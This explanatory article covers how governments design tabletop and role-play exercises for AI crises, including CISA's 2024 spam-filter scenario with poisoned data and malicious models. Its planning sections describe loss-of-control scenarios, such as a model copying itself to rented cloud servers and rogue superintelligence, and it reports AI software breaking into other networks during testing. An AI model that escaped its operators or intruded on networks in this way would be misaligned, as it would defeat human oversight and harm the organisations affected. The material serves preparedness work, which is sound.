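# Role-play and storyboarded scenarios for training government officials in AI crisis response

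## What these exercises are and how governments came to hold them

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a simulated incident, without operating real systems. Governments have rehearsed responses to floods, epidemics and cyberattacks this way for decades. Since 2024, some have done the same for incidents involving AI, such as the theft of a model, a cyberattack by AI agents, or a system that its developer can no longer control.

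A session might begin with twelve officials sitting around a table in a ministry. At ten past nine by the scenario's clock, they learn from a one-page note that the AI system an electricity grid operator uses to forecast demand has been giving wrong figures since midnight. Its supplier suspects tampering but cannot confirm it, and eleven other operators use the same product. The officials have half an hour to decide whether to tell those operators to switch it off. Somebody asks who has the authority to give that instruction, and nobody is sure.

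Practitioners call the note an *inject*, a piece of scenario information that participants get at a planned moment. It comes from a *storyboard*, the planned sequence of scenario events, each with its time, its recipients, and the question or decision it should prompt. American emergency managers call much the same document a master scenario events list. The half-hour is part of a *turn*, one round of play in which participants hear a briefing, discuss it and decide before the scenario moves on. A *facilitator* leads the discussion, often while playing a role such as national security adviser, which lets them press the group for an answer without stepping outside the story.

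In *role-play*, participants act as the holder of an assigned office, or as a company or foreign state. A finance ministry official may play the energy minister, or the supplier's head of security, whose lawyers are advising silence. Many tabletop exercises don't use role-play, and participants respond as they would in their own jobs.

On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of American power, water, banking and similar networks, ran what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise, held at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, drew more than 50 AI experts. Participants came from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice, and from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and smaller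 AI security firms. They worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and discussed who would notify whom.

### Tabletop, functional and technical exercises

The tabletop is the cheapest of several kinds of exercise. American exercise doctrine, which many other countries follow in outline, separates exercises based on discussion from those in which people act. In a *functional exercise*, staff carry out their real procedures in real time. They open the operations centre, ring the duty number and draft the actual warning, while a control team simulates the outside world. In technical cyber drills, specialists work directly on computer systems. In Locked Shields, run every year by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, national teams defend simulated networks against live attacks by another team.

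Each type of exercise can expose a different kind of failure. In a tabletop version of the grid scenario, an official says "we would phone the supplier", the others nod, and the discussion moves on. This shows what officials intend to do, but it is poor evidence of whether the plan would work. In a functional exercise, the same official makes the call and finds that the number belongs to a sales office. In a technical drill, the supplier's engineers try to establish whether anyone has altered the model, and may find that they have no clean copy to compare it with.

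These exercises are decent evidence of whether the people in the room agree on who decides. If two agencies each believe that the other one issues the warning, half an hour of discussion will usually reveal the disagreement, without a simulated network. Much of the uncertainty about AI incidents is about who decides, because the responsibilities are new. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* gives a modest and believable account of what the Reston session achieved. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the session had helped the agency work out whom to contact in the private sector during an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government.

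### What counts as an AI incident

CISA kept the scope of its two 2024 exercises narrow. Its page on them, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, gives the subject as "cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system". (The JCDC is the programme through which CISA plans with companies.) The AI system here is what an attacker breaks into, or a component of it. This is close to the usual meaning of an *AI security incident*, which is an event that harms or threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of systems and data connected to it. Examples include a stolen model, poisoned training data and a chatbot that leaks customer records.

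The discussion in Reston already went beyond that wording. Romans told Axios that hackers could use AI tools to speed up and scale their attacks, and Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that participants had speculated about future attacks "leveraging AI". By the following year, official texts also had this wider scope. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors on cybersecurity, asked whether response plans cover both AI-enhanced attacks and incidents specific to AI. Later exercises also covered attacks by AI agents acting with little human direction, and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it.

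An exercise's scope determines who should take part. When a criminal breaks into a hospital's AI system, the hospital will probably call for help, the police have an attacker to pursue, and the supplier has good reason to cooperate. A loss-of-control scenario may have no outside attacker, and the company with the best information may be the one whose conduct is in question. A reporting procedure that works well in the hospital case could fail completely in a loss-of-control scenario, so a good result in an exercise with CISA's 2024 scope is only weak evidence that officials could handle the scenarios that came later.

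### Training people, testing a plan, producing findings

Organisers hold these exercises for three purposes, often all at once. The first is to train officials to do better in a real crisis. The second is to test whether a written procedure works when people try to follow it. The third is to produce general research findings about how officials behave, which policies they tend to choose, or where a country's arrangements are weak.

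CISA's exercises show how easily testing plans and gathering knowledge can be confused with training people. CISA lists four objectives: to explore opportunities for sharing information, to examine how companies respond to a multistage AI incident, to find weaknesses in response plans, and to assess what government, industry and foreign partners need from one another. All four concern plans or knowledge rather than the skills of the people who attend. Yet the head of the AI security firm HiddenLayer called the first exercise "an invaluable training ground" in a statement that CISA collected. It may have been, but four hours shared among more than 50 people leaves each person less than five minutes to speak, even before subtracting time for opening and closing remarks.

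An exercise has to be designed differently depending on whether it is meant to teach, test a plan or support research. To teach, the facilitator stops the discussion when it goes wrong, explains the problem, and lets the group try again. Stepping in like this would defeat the purpose of a test, which is to let everyone see where the plan fails. In research, the facilitator has to treat every group alike, and so can't give the hints a good teacher would.

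Mixing them up afterwards does more damage. Suppose the grid session goes well because one participant happens to know the supplier's head of security and offers to call her. The organisers may report that the country's arrangements work, when they have learned only that this participant is useful. The plan, if there is one, played no part in the result, and the participant may be abroad when the next real incident happens.

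The opposite mistake is to assume that testing a plan also trains the staff who will carry it out. CISA's second exercise tested a draft *playbook* (a prepared plan that sets out who does what, in what order, for a given type of incident) with AI companies and firms that run critical infrastructure. This is a sensible way to improve a draft, but anyone who learned the steps that day learned a version the agency meant to revise, and most of the staff who would be on duty in a real incident did not take part.

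Claims like "when officials face a rogue AI, they do X" need the most care. One session shows only how one group responded to one script, and the scriptwriter chose which options looked attractive. If switching off the system has few drawbacks in the storyboard, officials will switch it off. To learn anything general, researchers have to run the same scenario with many groups, record the decisions consistently, and ideally change one feature between groups to see whether the decisions change. Few government exercises attempt this, and most don't need to.

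### Two older traditions

These exercises come partly from emergency management. Civil defence planners rehearsed for nuclear attack throughout the Cold War, and disaster agencies later did the same for storms, earthquakes and industrial accidents. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government standardised the practice in the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, which set out standard exercise types and a standard after-action report on what happened and what should change. The best-known warning from this tradition is Hurricane Pam, a 2004 exercise in which federal and Louisiana officials worked through a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They foresaw much of what Hurricane Katrina did to the city thirteen months later, but the plans that were supposed to follow from the exercise were still unfinished when Katrina struck. Cybersecurity agencies adopted the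 method soon after, and the US Department of Homeland Security held Cyber Storm, its first national cyber exercise, in 2006.

The other line is crisis gaming, which supplied the role-play. In the 1820s, Prussian officers moved blocks across maps while an umpire, an early forerunner of the facilitator, ruled on the results. In the 1950s, social scientists at RAND, an American research organisation that then worked mainly for the Air Force, replaced the armies with governments. Specialists on each country played its leaders and argued their way through an international crisis. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, who helped design these games, thought they were better for educating players than for forecasting events. People have therefore disputed what a game can prove for about as long as political games have existed, but the format still spread. In Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise on a smallpox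 attack, former senator Sam Nunn played the president. RAND developed its Day After exercises in the 1990s for nuclear and then cyber crises, and later adapted them to AI.

### From Reston to the G7

The main public exercises on AI incidents fall within little more than two years.

- On 13 June 2024 CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise, in Reston.
- Later in 2024 CISA held a second one, with companies that use AI in critical infrastructure, and tested its draft playbook there.
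- In February 2025 a crisis exercise took place around the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies in Paris.
- From 2025 RAND ran a series of AI exercises in its Day After format, in which participants act as senior advisers in a crisis that unfolds over a few turns.
- In July 2026 an account appeared of sessions in Europe that had brought out gaps between the organisations involved.
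- On 16 October 2026 Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 finance ministers had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models.

The G7 plan grew out of exercises the G7 was already holding. In 2024 the G7 Cyber Expert Group rehearsed for a large cyberattack on the financial systems of all seven countries at once, with 23 financial authorities and some private firms taking part, according to the Banque de France. The group held another such exercise on 18 May 2026, and the US Treasury (2026) announced that the group had also adopted a long-term strategy to hold them more often. The 2026 exercise tested improvements that came out of earlier ones, so it is a fairly clear case of an exercise for testing plans. The Treasury did not mention AI when it described the scenario.

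The ministers were already working on AI separately. At a press conference in May, Katayama said that cyber experts and the ministers' deputies would spend the coming month developing concrete measures (translation published by Japan's Financial Services Agency, 2026). Events added pressure. According to Johan Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026), hackers who reportedly used advanced AI tools had exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people at South Korean banks, and the International Monetary Fund had warned that in more than 70% of cases in 2026 software suppliers barely managed to close a vulnerability before someone exploited it, up 20 percentage points in a year.

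Colliander, citing Reuters, reports that in Bangkok the ministers approved exercises that simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how the financial authorities respond. An official at Japan's finance ministry said the authorities would use the results to check existing procedures and revise their crisis handbooks. Private banks may join, depending on the scenario.

The official record is less detailed. *G7*, a report from the Italian newswire Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, quotes the French presidency's communiqué, in which the ministers "discussed" the effect of frontier AI models on cyber risk in finance and ways to strengthen collective preparedness. The quoted passage does not mention exercises, and Radiocor treated it as only partial confirmation of a *Financial Times* report about them. Radiocor also describes the aim differently, as assessing how dangerous frontier AI agents are. A tabletop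 exercise cannot assess that, because no AI system runs during one and the scriptwriter decides how capable the fictional agents are. It can let authorities test their own handbooks, which is the aim the Japanese official described.

EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported on 17 October that officials had not announced a date for the G7 exercises. InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026), a Ukrainian report from the same day, adds that the length and scenarios had not been published. The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027, so much of the work of storyboarding the exercises may fall to the US Treasury.

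## Setting the aim and choosing the incident

The aim of an exercise should be something that the group could visibly fail to do. "Prepare for AI crises" is too vague because any session would satisfy it. Organisers can find a better aim by asking what they fear would go wrong. If they fear that three agencies would spend the first morning arguing over which of them is in charge, the aim could be for officials to "agree within 30 minutes which agency leads". The time limit lets an observer tell whether they succeeded.

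That version is still flawed, because twelve people can agree on the wrong agency. A more precise aim would be: "Within 30 minutes of the first report, and without hints from the facilitator, the group names the lead agency and the law or plan that gives it the job." The observer can check that answer against the documents. If no document gives the answer, the organisers have found a gap in the plan. The time limit should come from the incident. If grid operators must commit to the next day's generation at noon, a decision at one o'clock is of little use.

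Under American exercise doctrine, objectives should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Published objectives are often looser. CISA's in 2024 relied on verbs such as "explore" and "examine", which give people a topic to discuss. Loose wording is forgivable in a first exercise, when the organisers don't yet know what might fail. The wording should also fit the purpose. A training objective describes what each participant should be able to do by the end, such as name the lead agency in a new case without help. A research objective is a question, such as whether groups settle on a leader sooner when the scenario includes a foreign attacker.

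### From the aim to the incident

The objective of an exercise determines much of the incident. An exercise about which agency should lead needs an incident that at least two agencies could claim. One suitable incident is a hospital triage model that starts giving dangerous advice, where the cause could be tampering or a bad update. The health ministry, the medical devices regulator and the cybersecurity agency could each argue that they should lead. Ransomware on a ministry's servers would be unsuitable because participants would quickly agree that the cybersecurity agency should lead.

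The incident's severity also needs to be chosen carefully. If the harm is slight, officials will sensibly leave it to the company. If thousands of people are dying, the head of government takes over and officials no longer have to decide which agency leads.

The date of the incident determines what participants can take for granted. To test a plan, organisers should set the incident tomorrow morning, with today's laws, staff and phone numbers. To learn which extra powers a government will need, they can set it years ahead, though participants may then invent convenient laws and agencies. RAND chooses a point in between, 12 to 18 months ahead.

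### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

This still leaves many possible incidents. Governments usually choose from the top of a risk register, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact. This works well for common incidents. For example, a government with five years of records on chatbots leaking customer data can estimate how often leaks happen and what they cost.

Expected-cost estimates are much less reliable for rare events. In an invented example, a data leak has a 10% chance of happening in a given year and would cost £100 million, so its expected cost is £10 million a year. A runaway AI system has a 0.1% chance and would cost £50 billion, so its expected cost is £50 million a year, which ranks it above the leak. But if one expert puts the chance of a runaway system at 0.01% and another at 1%, its expected cost ranges from £5 million to £500 million a year, or from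 half that of the leak to fifty times as much.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments are in roughly this position with AI, since experts' timelines for it differ by orders of magnitude. They point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that assessors think is less likely than once in 100,000 years. British officials also class AI as a chronic pressure rather than a source of sudden crises.

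Their example of a ranking that left a country poorly prepared is the UK's risk register, which put pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020. The UK prepared for influenza, but its preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. This is weaker evidence against ranking than it looks, because a pandemic did come and the register was about right on the kind of danger. The planners' mistake was to prepare for only one version of that danger, and an exercise organiser who writes a single scenario for the top risk could easily repeat it.

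### Sampling a library of scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues instead propose capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security departments already use. Planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without assuming which one will come.

The first step is to build a varied library. The team, part of a research programme called the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, chose four classes of threat and varied three yes-or-no features within each, giving eight combinations per class.

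| Threat class | Features that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in few hands or many? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority? Is the AI in few hands or many? |
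| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the AI in few hands or many? Does it act without human approval? |

Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the team kept the more severe. The library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another; four full sets would make 32. Fixing the features in advance is meant to keep scenario writers from returning to their favourite subject. The US government once derived a list of capabilities from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve of those scenarios concerned terrorism, and the list also emphasised terrorism.

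The team then listed 65 capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, as in "contain" and "deployment", which means cutting off a system that is already in use. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and goes through the scenario's timeline, looking for the earliest moment at which three things are true: the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know of it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. At that point the rater judges how useful the capability would be. The full set of criteria is short:

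- *Applicable* (yes or no): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable* (yes or no): could a competent government improvise it in time, with no specific preparation?
- *Necessary* (yes or no): would the response fail without it?
- *Effectiveness* (1 to 3): 1 means no better than doing nothing, and 3 means that it changes the course of the crisis.
- *Externalities* (1 to 3): 1 means that it costs only money and effort, and 3 means severe harm, for instance to people who were in little danger to begin with.

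Each scenario also has a severity from 1 (national) to 3 (existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival).

Finally, the government picks a decision rule. Planners calculate the share of scenarios in which each capability passes. In the table below, A stands for applicable, N for necessary, E for effectiveness, X for externalities and S for severity.

| Decision rule | Condition | In plain words |
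|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | It helps and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | It changes the course of the crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | It helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N, E ≥ 2 | It helps and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | N, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | It has no substitute in the most severe scenarios |

A capability has to meet every part of the condition, so great effectiveness cannot make up for severe harm to bystanders.

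### What the pilot found

The team tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They assigned the ratings themselves, at most two per capability, and experimented with language models as additional raters.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except decisive-only. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system passed in 32%, more than any other capability. Mobilising institutions helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis.

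The team judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The shortfall, meaning the share of cases in which a scenario required something a government could not improvise, was 62% for loss of control, 57% for power concentration, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing institutions could handle more of the response to the last two. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the team concluded that a government lacking any one of them might as well lack them all. No capability was indispensable in a scenario about winning a race to human-level AI. The team suggested that either the list is incomplete or crisis response is the wrong approach to that problem.

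The team treats these rankings as tentative, and anyone planning an exercise should too. The full matrix has 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, each requiring several judgements, and the team had time to cover only a fifth of the capabilities. Coordination also did well partly because a capability needs an effectiveness of only 2 to count as no-regret, which favours anything mildly useful in every crisis. The method still relies on some prediction. The team acknowledges that when every scenario counts equally, the mix of scenarios in the library acts as a hidden set of weights. It also found that most of its scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than a slow one.

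Organisers can use the approach without filling in the matrix. They need a scenario in which the capability they want to test is applicable, necessary and hard to improvise. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would own the problem, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Each question could become an exercise objective with little rewording. In the pilot, scenarios differed about as much within a threat class as between classes, so organisers planning a series may test more of a government with two cyber incidents, one deliberate and one accidental, than with two incidents from different classes.

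### A small worked example

The matrix below is an example, with ratings made up to show how the rules work. A dash means the scenario does not require the capability.

| Capability | Someone alters a grid operator's forecasts | A gang runs a stolen model from hundreds of cloud accounts | A model copies itself to rented servers | No-regret | Decisive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene agencies under one lead | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
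| Warn organisations at risk | E2, X1 | E2, X2 | E1, X2 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Order cloud companies to cut off servers | – | E1, X3 | E3, X2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The cut-off order works poorly against the gang, which opens new accounts while innocent customers lose their service. It could end the crisis if used against the model on rented servers.

A government that follows the no-regret rule will put convening the agencies first. It can rehearse that with any of the three incidents, and a suitable objective is "agree within 30 minutes which agency leads". A government that follows the decisive-only rule will put the cut-off order first, so its exercise has to use the model that copies itself. Its objective might be "within 30 minutes, identify who can sign the order and under which law". Either choice is defensible, but ministers should make it knowingly, because otherwise the scenario's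 writer will make it for them.

### The Ottawa workshop on AI in 2030

Canada's government has used a varied set of scenarios to look further ahead. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

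In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that the organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. This gave five versions of 2030.

- In *AI stall*, systems are about as capable as they were at the time of the workshop and easier to control. The main security worry is misuse.
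- In *precarious precipice*, AI is advanced but still short of human level, and people gradually hand over their decisions to it.
- In *hypercompetition*, rivals each control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and might go to war.
- In *hyperpower*, a single actor controls the only superintelligence and could become a global tyrant.
- In *rogue ASI* (artificial superintelligence), nobody can control one or more such systems.

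The main finding was that governments must prepare for this whole range, including AI at or above human level within five years. Participants' recommendations included arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, checks to stop one faction in a company or government from seizing control of AI, and limits on AI in critical areas such as nuclear launch. The report also calls on governments to prevent anyone from developing human-level AI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

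The workshop's value was in getting security officials to think about policies that would take years to put in place. It provides little evidence about what 2030 will be like. The organisers chose the scenarios partly to illuminate neglected risks, and three of the five contained a superintelligence. After spending a day on those scenarios, a group was unlikely to conclude that governments could ignore the subject. The final text also may not reflect every participant's views.

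It was closer to a foresight exercise than to a tabletop, because its scenarios describe conditions in the world and none starts with a first report and a deadline. To turn *hypercompetition* into a crisis exercise, someone would still have to write an opening event, such as a phone call reporting an incident.

### Speculative crises and ordinary failures

Scenarios about rogue superintelligence invite the complaint that officials are rehearsing science fiction while AI fails in ordinary ways. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) makes this complaint about the whole public debate on AI. Biddle writes that politicians, the technology industry and the press are transfixed by the question of whether rogue AI will end humanity, and that few of them seem to be asking the US Department of Defense that question.

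Biddle's example is a story that CNN had published ten days earlier, on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of what followed. Four sources said that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two described armed personnel preparing to board it, and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

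All of this depends on unnamed sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), a personal newsletter that retells the story, adds that the Pentagon did not comment and that the analyst used AI again to put the false conclusion into the standard format of an intelligence report. The formatting would help explain why officers trusted the conclusion, but this detail needs a better source.

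Three senior Democratic senators then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Citing press reports, they wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", a falsehood that a model presents as fact. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran, but that case is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had already reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error.

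We therefore know that several people gave CNN a detailed account of a near miss, and that senators took it seriously enough to demand an inquiry. The central claim, that a chatbot's mistake almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship, is plausible, but no public official finding in these accounts supports it. The claim that the mistake "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

If the account is right, it exposes a weakness in how organisers choose incidents. Nobody attacked anything, and the chatbot failed in a way that chatbots often do, so an exercise with CISA's 2024 scope would probably have left the case out. The case also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four threat classes in the capability-planning library. The human behaviour behind it may be common. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites Wharton researchers who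 found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

Defenders of the more extreme scenarios can reply that officials cannot learn to handle rare, severe events from experience. An office that uses chatbots every day will soon see one make a mistake, and it can then check a sample of old reports and change its rules without convening senior officials. But few governments will get any practice with a runaway AI system before they have to deal with one. Such scenarios have also become less speculative. Biddle's own article mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their software unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during internal testing.

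This is a good argument for rehearsing severe incidents, but the ship incident was also severe in its possible consequences, even though its cause was ordinary. Very few officers will ever face a false report while planes are in the air, so they cannot learn from experience how to handle it. An organiser who accepts both the objection and the reply could run that incident. The objective might be: "Before anyone boards the ship, the officers on duty ask where the claim about its cargo came from, and name the person who can call off the operation."

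## Writing the storyboard

Once the organisers have an objective and an incident, someone has to write the injects, the events that reach the right people at the right moments. The best place to start is a full account of what happened in the incident, including the parts participants will never see. Writers who begin with the injects tend to make up the explanation as they go. A participant who asks whether the supplier changed anything last night can then get an answer that contradicts what someone else heard an hour earlier.

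### The hidden story and who can see it

Planners who follow the federal manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), call the fixed facts of a scenario its *ground truth*. The manual lists the document among those for exercises in which people carry out real procedures. A tabletop needs one too, because the facilitator has to answer questions from it. One page is usually enough. For the invented trouble with the electricity forecasts, it might read:

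> At 23:40 an intruder logs in to the supplier's network with a contractor's stolen password and alters the temperature data that the forecasting model uses. The intruder does not change the model. Of the twelve grid operators that use the product, four rely on this temperature data and eight have their own. The intruder is still logged in at 09:00 the next morning.

The writer then decides when each participant could learn each fact.

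| Fact | Affected grid operator | Supplier | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecasts are wrong | 07:30 | 08:15 | 09:10 |
| Someone used a contractor's password overnight | Never | 08:30 | When it asks the supplier |
| Only four operators use the altered data | Never | 10:15 | When it asks the supplier, after 10:15 |
| The intruder is still logged in | Never | 10:40 | 10:45 |

The most useful entries are those that officials learn only if they ask. For example, officials may order all twelve operators to switch off if they don't ask the supplier the question that reveals eight are safe. The table also prevents a common mistake, where a facilitator tries to help by giving the ministry information that nobody in the story knows yet.

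### From events to decisions

Mine-safety training offers a general method for the next steps. The University of Arizona's *Storyboarding Design Activity*, produced with a grant from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, is a short worksheet for people who design emergency exercises. The designer first writes a narrative of one to five paragraphs, in the present tense and in short sentences, that makes the times and causes clear. The designer then lists events that could follow from it, and reports of real accidents are a good source for these. The designer keeps only the events that lead to actions relevant to the learning objectives, and writes the expected action beside each one. The worksheet also has a space for mitigations, such as warning systems and rules on whom to notify.

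Expected actions come in three kinds: finding something out, making sense of it by consulting plans and other people, and deciding, which includes putting the matter off or ignoring it. Government storyboards easily fill up with the first two kinds because officials are good at asking for briefings and discussing them.

In a mine, expected actions usually come from an operating procedure or a response plan. For an AI incident, there may be no such plan, or it may not cover the case. If the writer can't fill in the expected action, they have found a gap weeks before the exercise and should tell whoever owns the plan.

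The last part of the worksheet is a matrix of consequences. Here it is for the decision to tell all twelve grid operators to switch off the forecasting system:

| | If we do | If we don't |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | Staff return to manual forecasts, which are less accurate | Four operators buy too little electricity for the evening |
| What won't happen | The altered figures won't reach any control room | Eight operators won't lose a system that works |

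Filling in all four cells makes the writer work out the harm from doing nothing, which is easy to leave out. In this case, it also shows a better option: find out which operators use the altered data and warn only those. The storyboard should leave room for a group to discover this option.

Participants should then see the results of their choices. According to the Arizona worksheet, this is necessary for learning. In *Improving Safety Training Through Gamification*, Brown and Poulton, two researchers at the university, found four main problems with training in hazardous industries: it was hard to get to, lacked context, had no consequences and gave people no chance to practise. Their findings are a good reason to include consequences when training officials, though the evidence is about industrial workers. A miner who takes the wrong exit in a simulated fire can see the mistake, but whether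 a ministry was wrong to switch off a forecasting system may depend on facts that the scriptwriter invented. The facilitator should therefore present the result as one plausible outcome.

Showing consequences also makes the storyboard longer. Two options at each of five decisions produce 32 possible paths, which is too many to write out, so writers usually let the paths rejoin. For example, if the ministry orders the switch-off, participants learn in the next inject that two operators have misjudged demand, and if it waits, they learn of a shortage in one region. In both cases, they must then decide who speaks to the public.

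### Times, questions and spares

In the federal manual, the entry for each inject has a number, a scenario time, an event type, a means of delivery, a sender, a recipient, the message, the expected response, the objective it serves, and notes. A small tabletop exercise can use fewer fields, but it should include the sender, because officials treat the same fact differently depending on whether it comes from the supplier's lawyer or a journalist.

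Each inject also needs a question and an intended outcome. The outcome should describe something an observer could see, such as "the group names one agency to issue the warning and sets a time". It shouldn't name the agency unless a law or plan already does, or the facilitator will be tempted to steer people towards that answer.

Groups rarely keep to the timetable. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), written for organisations that run their own tabletops, advises planners to fit the questions to the time available for each module and to have about half a dozen spare ones ready in case a module finishes early. The spare questions go in the facilitator's handbook, not the players' manual.

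Planners also write *contingency injects*, which they use only if the group doesn't take an expected action. For example, if the ministry never asks how many operators are affected, the supplier might phone at 10:20 and give the figure. When the exercise is testing a plan, the observers have to record that the group needed the call.

The handbook encourages players to make decisions without time pressure, and the exercise can succeed even if the group doesn't finish every item. This works well when the aim is for agencies to get to know each other, but it conflicts with an objective like "agree within 30 minutes which agency leads". Organisers who set such a limit should announce it at the start and keep to it.

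### CISA's spam-filter scenario

CISA has published the scenario from the first of its two AI exercises, held in Reston in June 2024. It has 14 dated events in three modules, running from Day 1 to Day 64. In the scenario, an organisation's email system relies on an AI spam filter that the organisation has customised, and attackers get past it. The problem stems from a poisoned dataset, meaning data that someone has tampered with so that a model trained on it learns the wrong patterns. The scenario also includes the download of a malicious model, a file that looks like an ordinary AI model but harms whoever uses it.

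These are good choices for an exercise about sharing information, because any other organisation that uses the same data or has downloaded the same file is also in danger, and the first victim has information it needs. The first symptom is also mild. An organisation that notices more junk mail than usual has no obvious reason to ring the FBI, so the players have to decide when to start treating the problem as an incident.

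The long timeline suits the attack, because poisoned data does nothing until somebody trains a model on it, and the effects may take weeks to show. On average, almost five days pass between events. Each minute of a four-hour session covers about six hours of the story, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would pass in less than four minutes. The scenario is well suited to discussing what companies should share and when, but much less suited to practising decisions under time pressure.

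Some of the government players sat out the first two modules and joined for the third. According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024), this was meant to simulate how companies would work with newcomers after an incident had already occurred. The officials had not heard the earlier discussion, as would probably be the case in a real incident. The company players had to decide what to tell them, such as when the trouble started, where the data came from and who else might be affected, and the officials had to work out what to ask. If the officials had listened from the beginning, they would already have known the answers, and nobody would have noticed if the companies left something out.

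This arrangement lets observers list ten facts from the first two modules before the session, then count how many reach the officials in the first 20 minutes of the third. The count is likely to overstate how much officials would learn in a real attack. Companies that have volunteered for a government exercise, with the officials in the same building, will probably share more than they would during a real attack with their lawyers on the line.

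Deliberately giving players unequal knowledge creates practical problems. If the three modules were equally long, the late arrivals sat out 160 of the 240 minutes, which is a lot to ask of senior people. Organisers could give them other work while they wait, such as handling a vague complaint from a second victim. Organisers also have to print the modules separately. Under CISA's handbook, players consult a manual containing the scenario and questions throughout the session, so late arrivals given the whole manual could read the first two modules before joining.

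Many exercises don't need any of this. The standard template from Missouri SEMA, the state's emergency management agency, includes the assumption that all players receive information at the same time. That is simpler, and it does no harm when an exercise tests whether a plan names a lead agency. But if everyone gets the same facts at once, organisers can't observe whether information travels. Parallel storylines, such as the two attack strands in the Paris exercise of February 2025, also need a record of who knows what.

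### How fast the story should move

CISA's session lasted 240 minutes, which leaves about 17 minutes for each of the 14 events. If opening remarks, a coffee break and closing comments take 30 minutes, that falls to 15. Reading out the event might take two minutes, and people need another minute to think, so about 12 minutes remain for discussion.

The average is a check on the design and need not be the timetable, because events in the same module can share a discussion. Three 70-minute modules would each allow ten minutes for reading out four or five events and an hour for three questions. This is probably the only way to get a serious discussion out of so many events. Most of the 14 events then supply background to a few decisions, and the writer should know which events are background.

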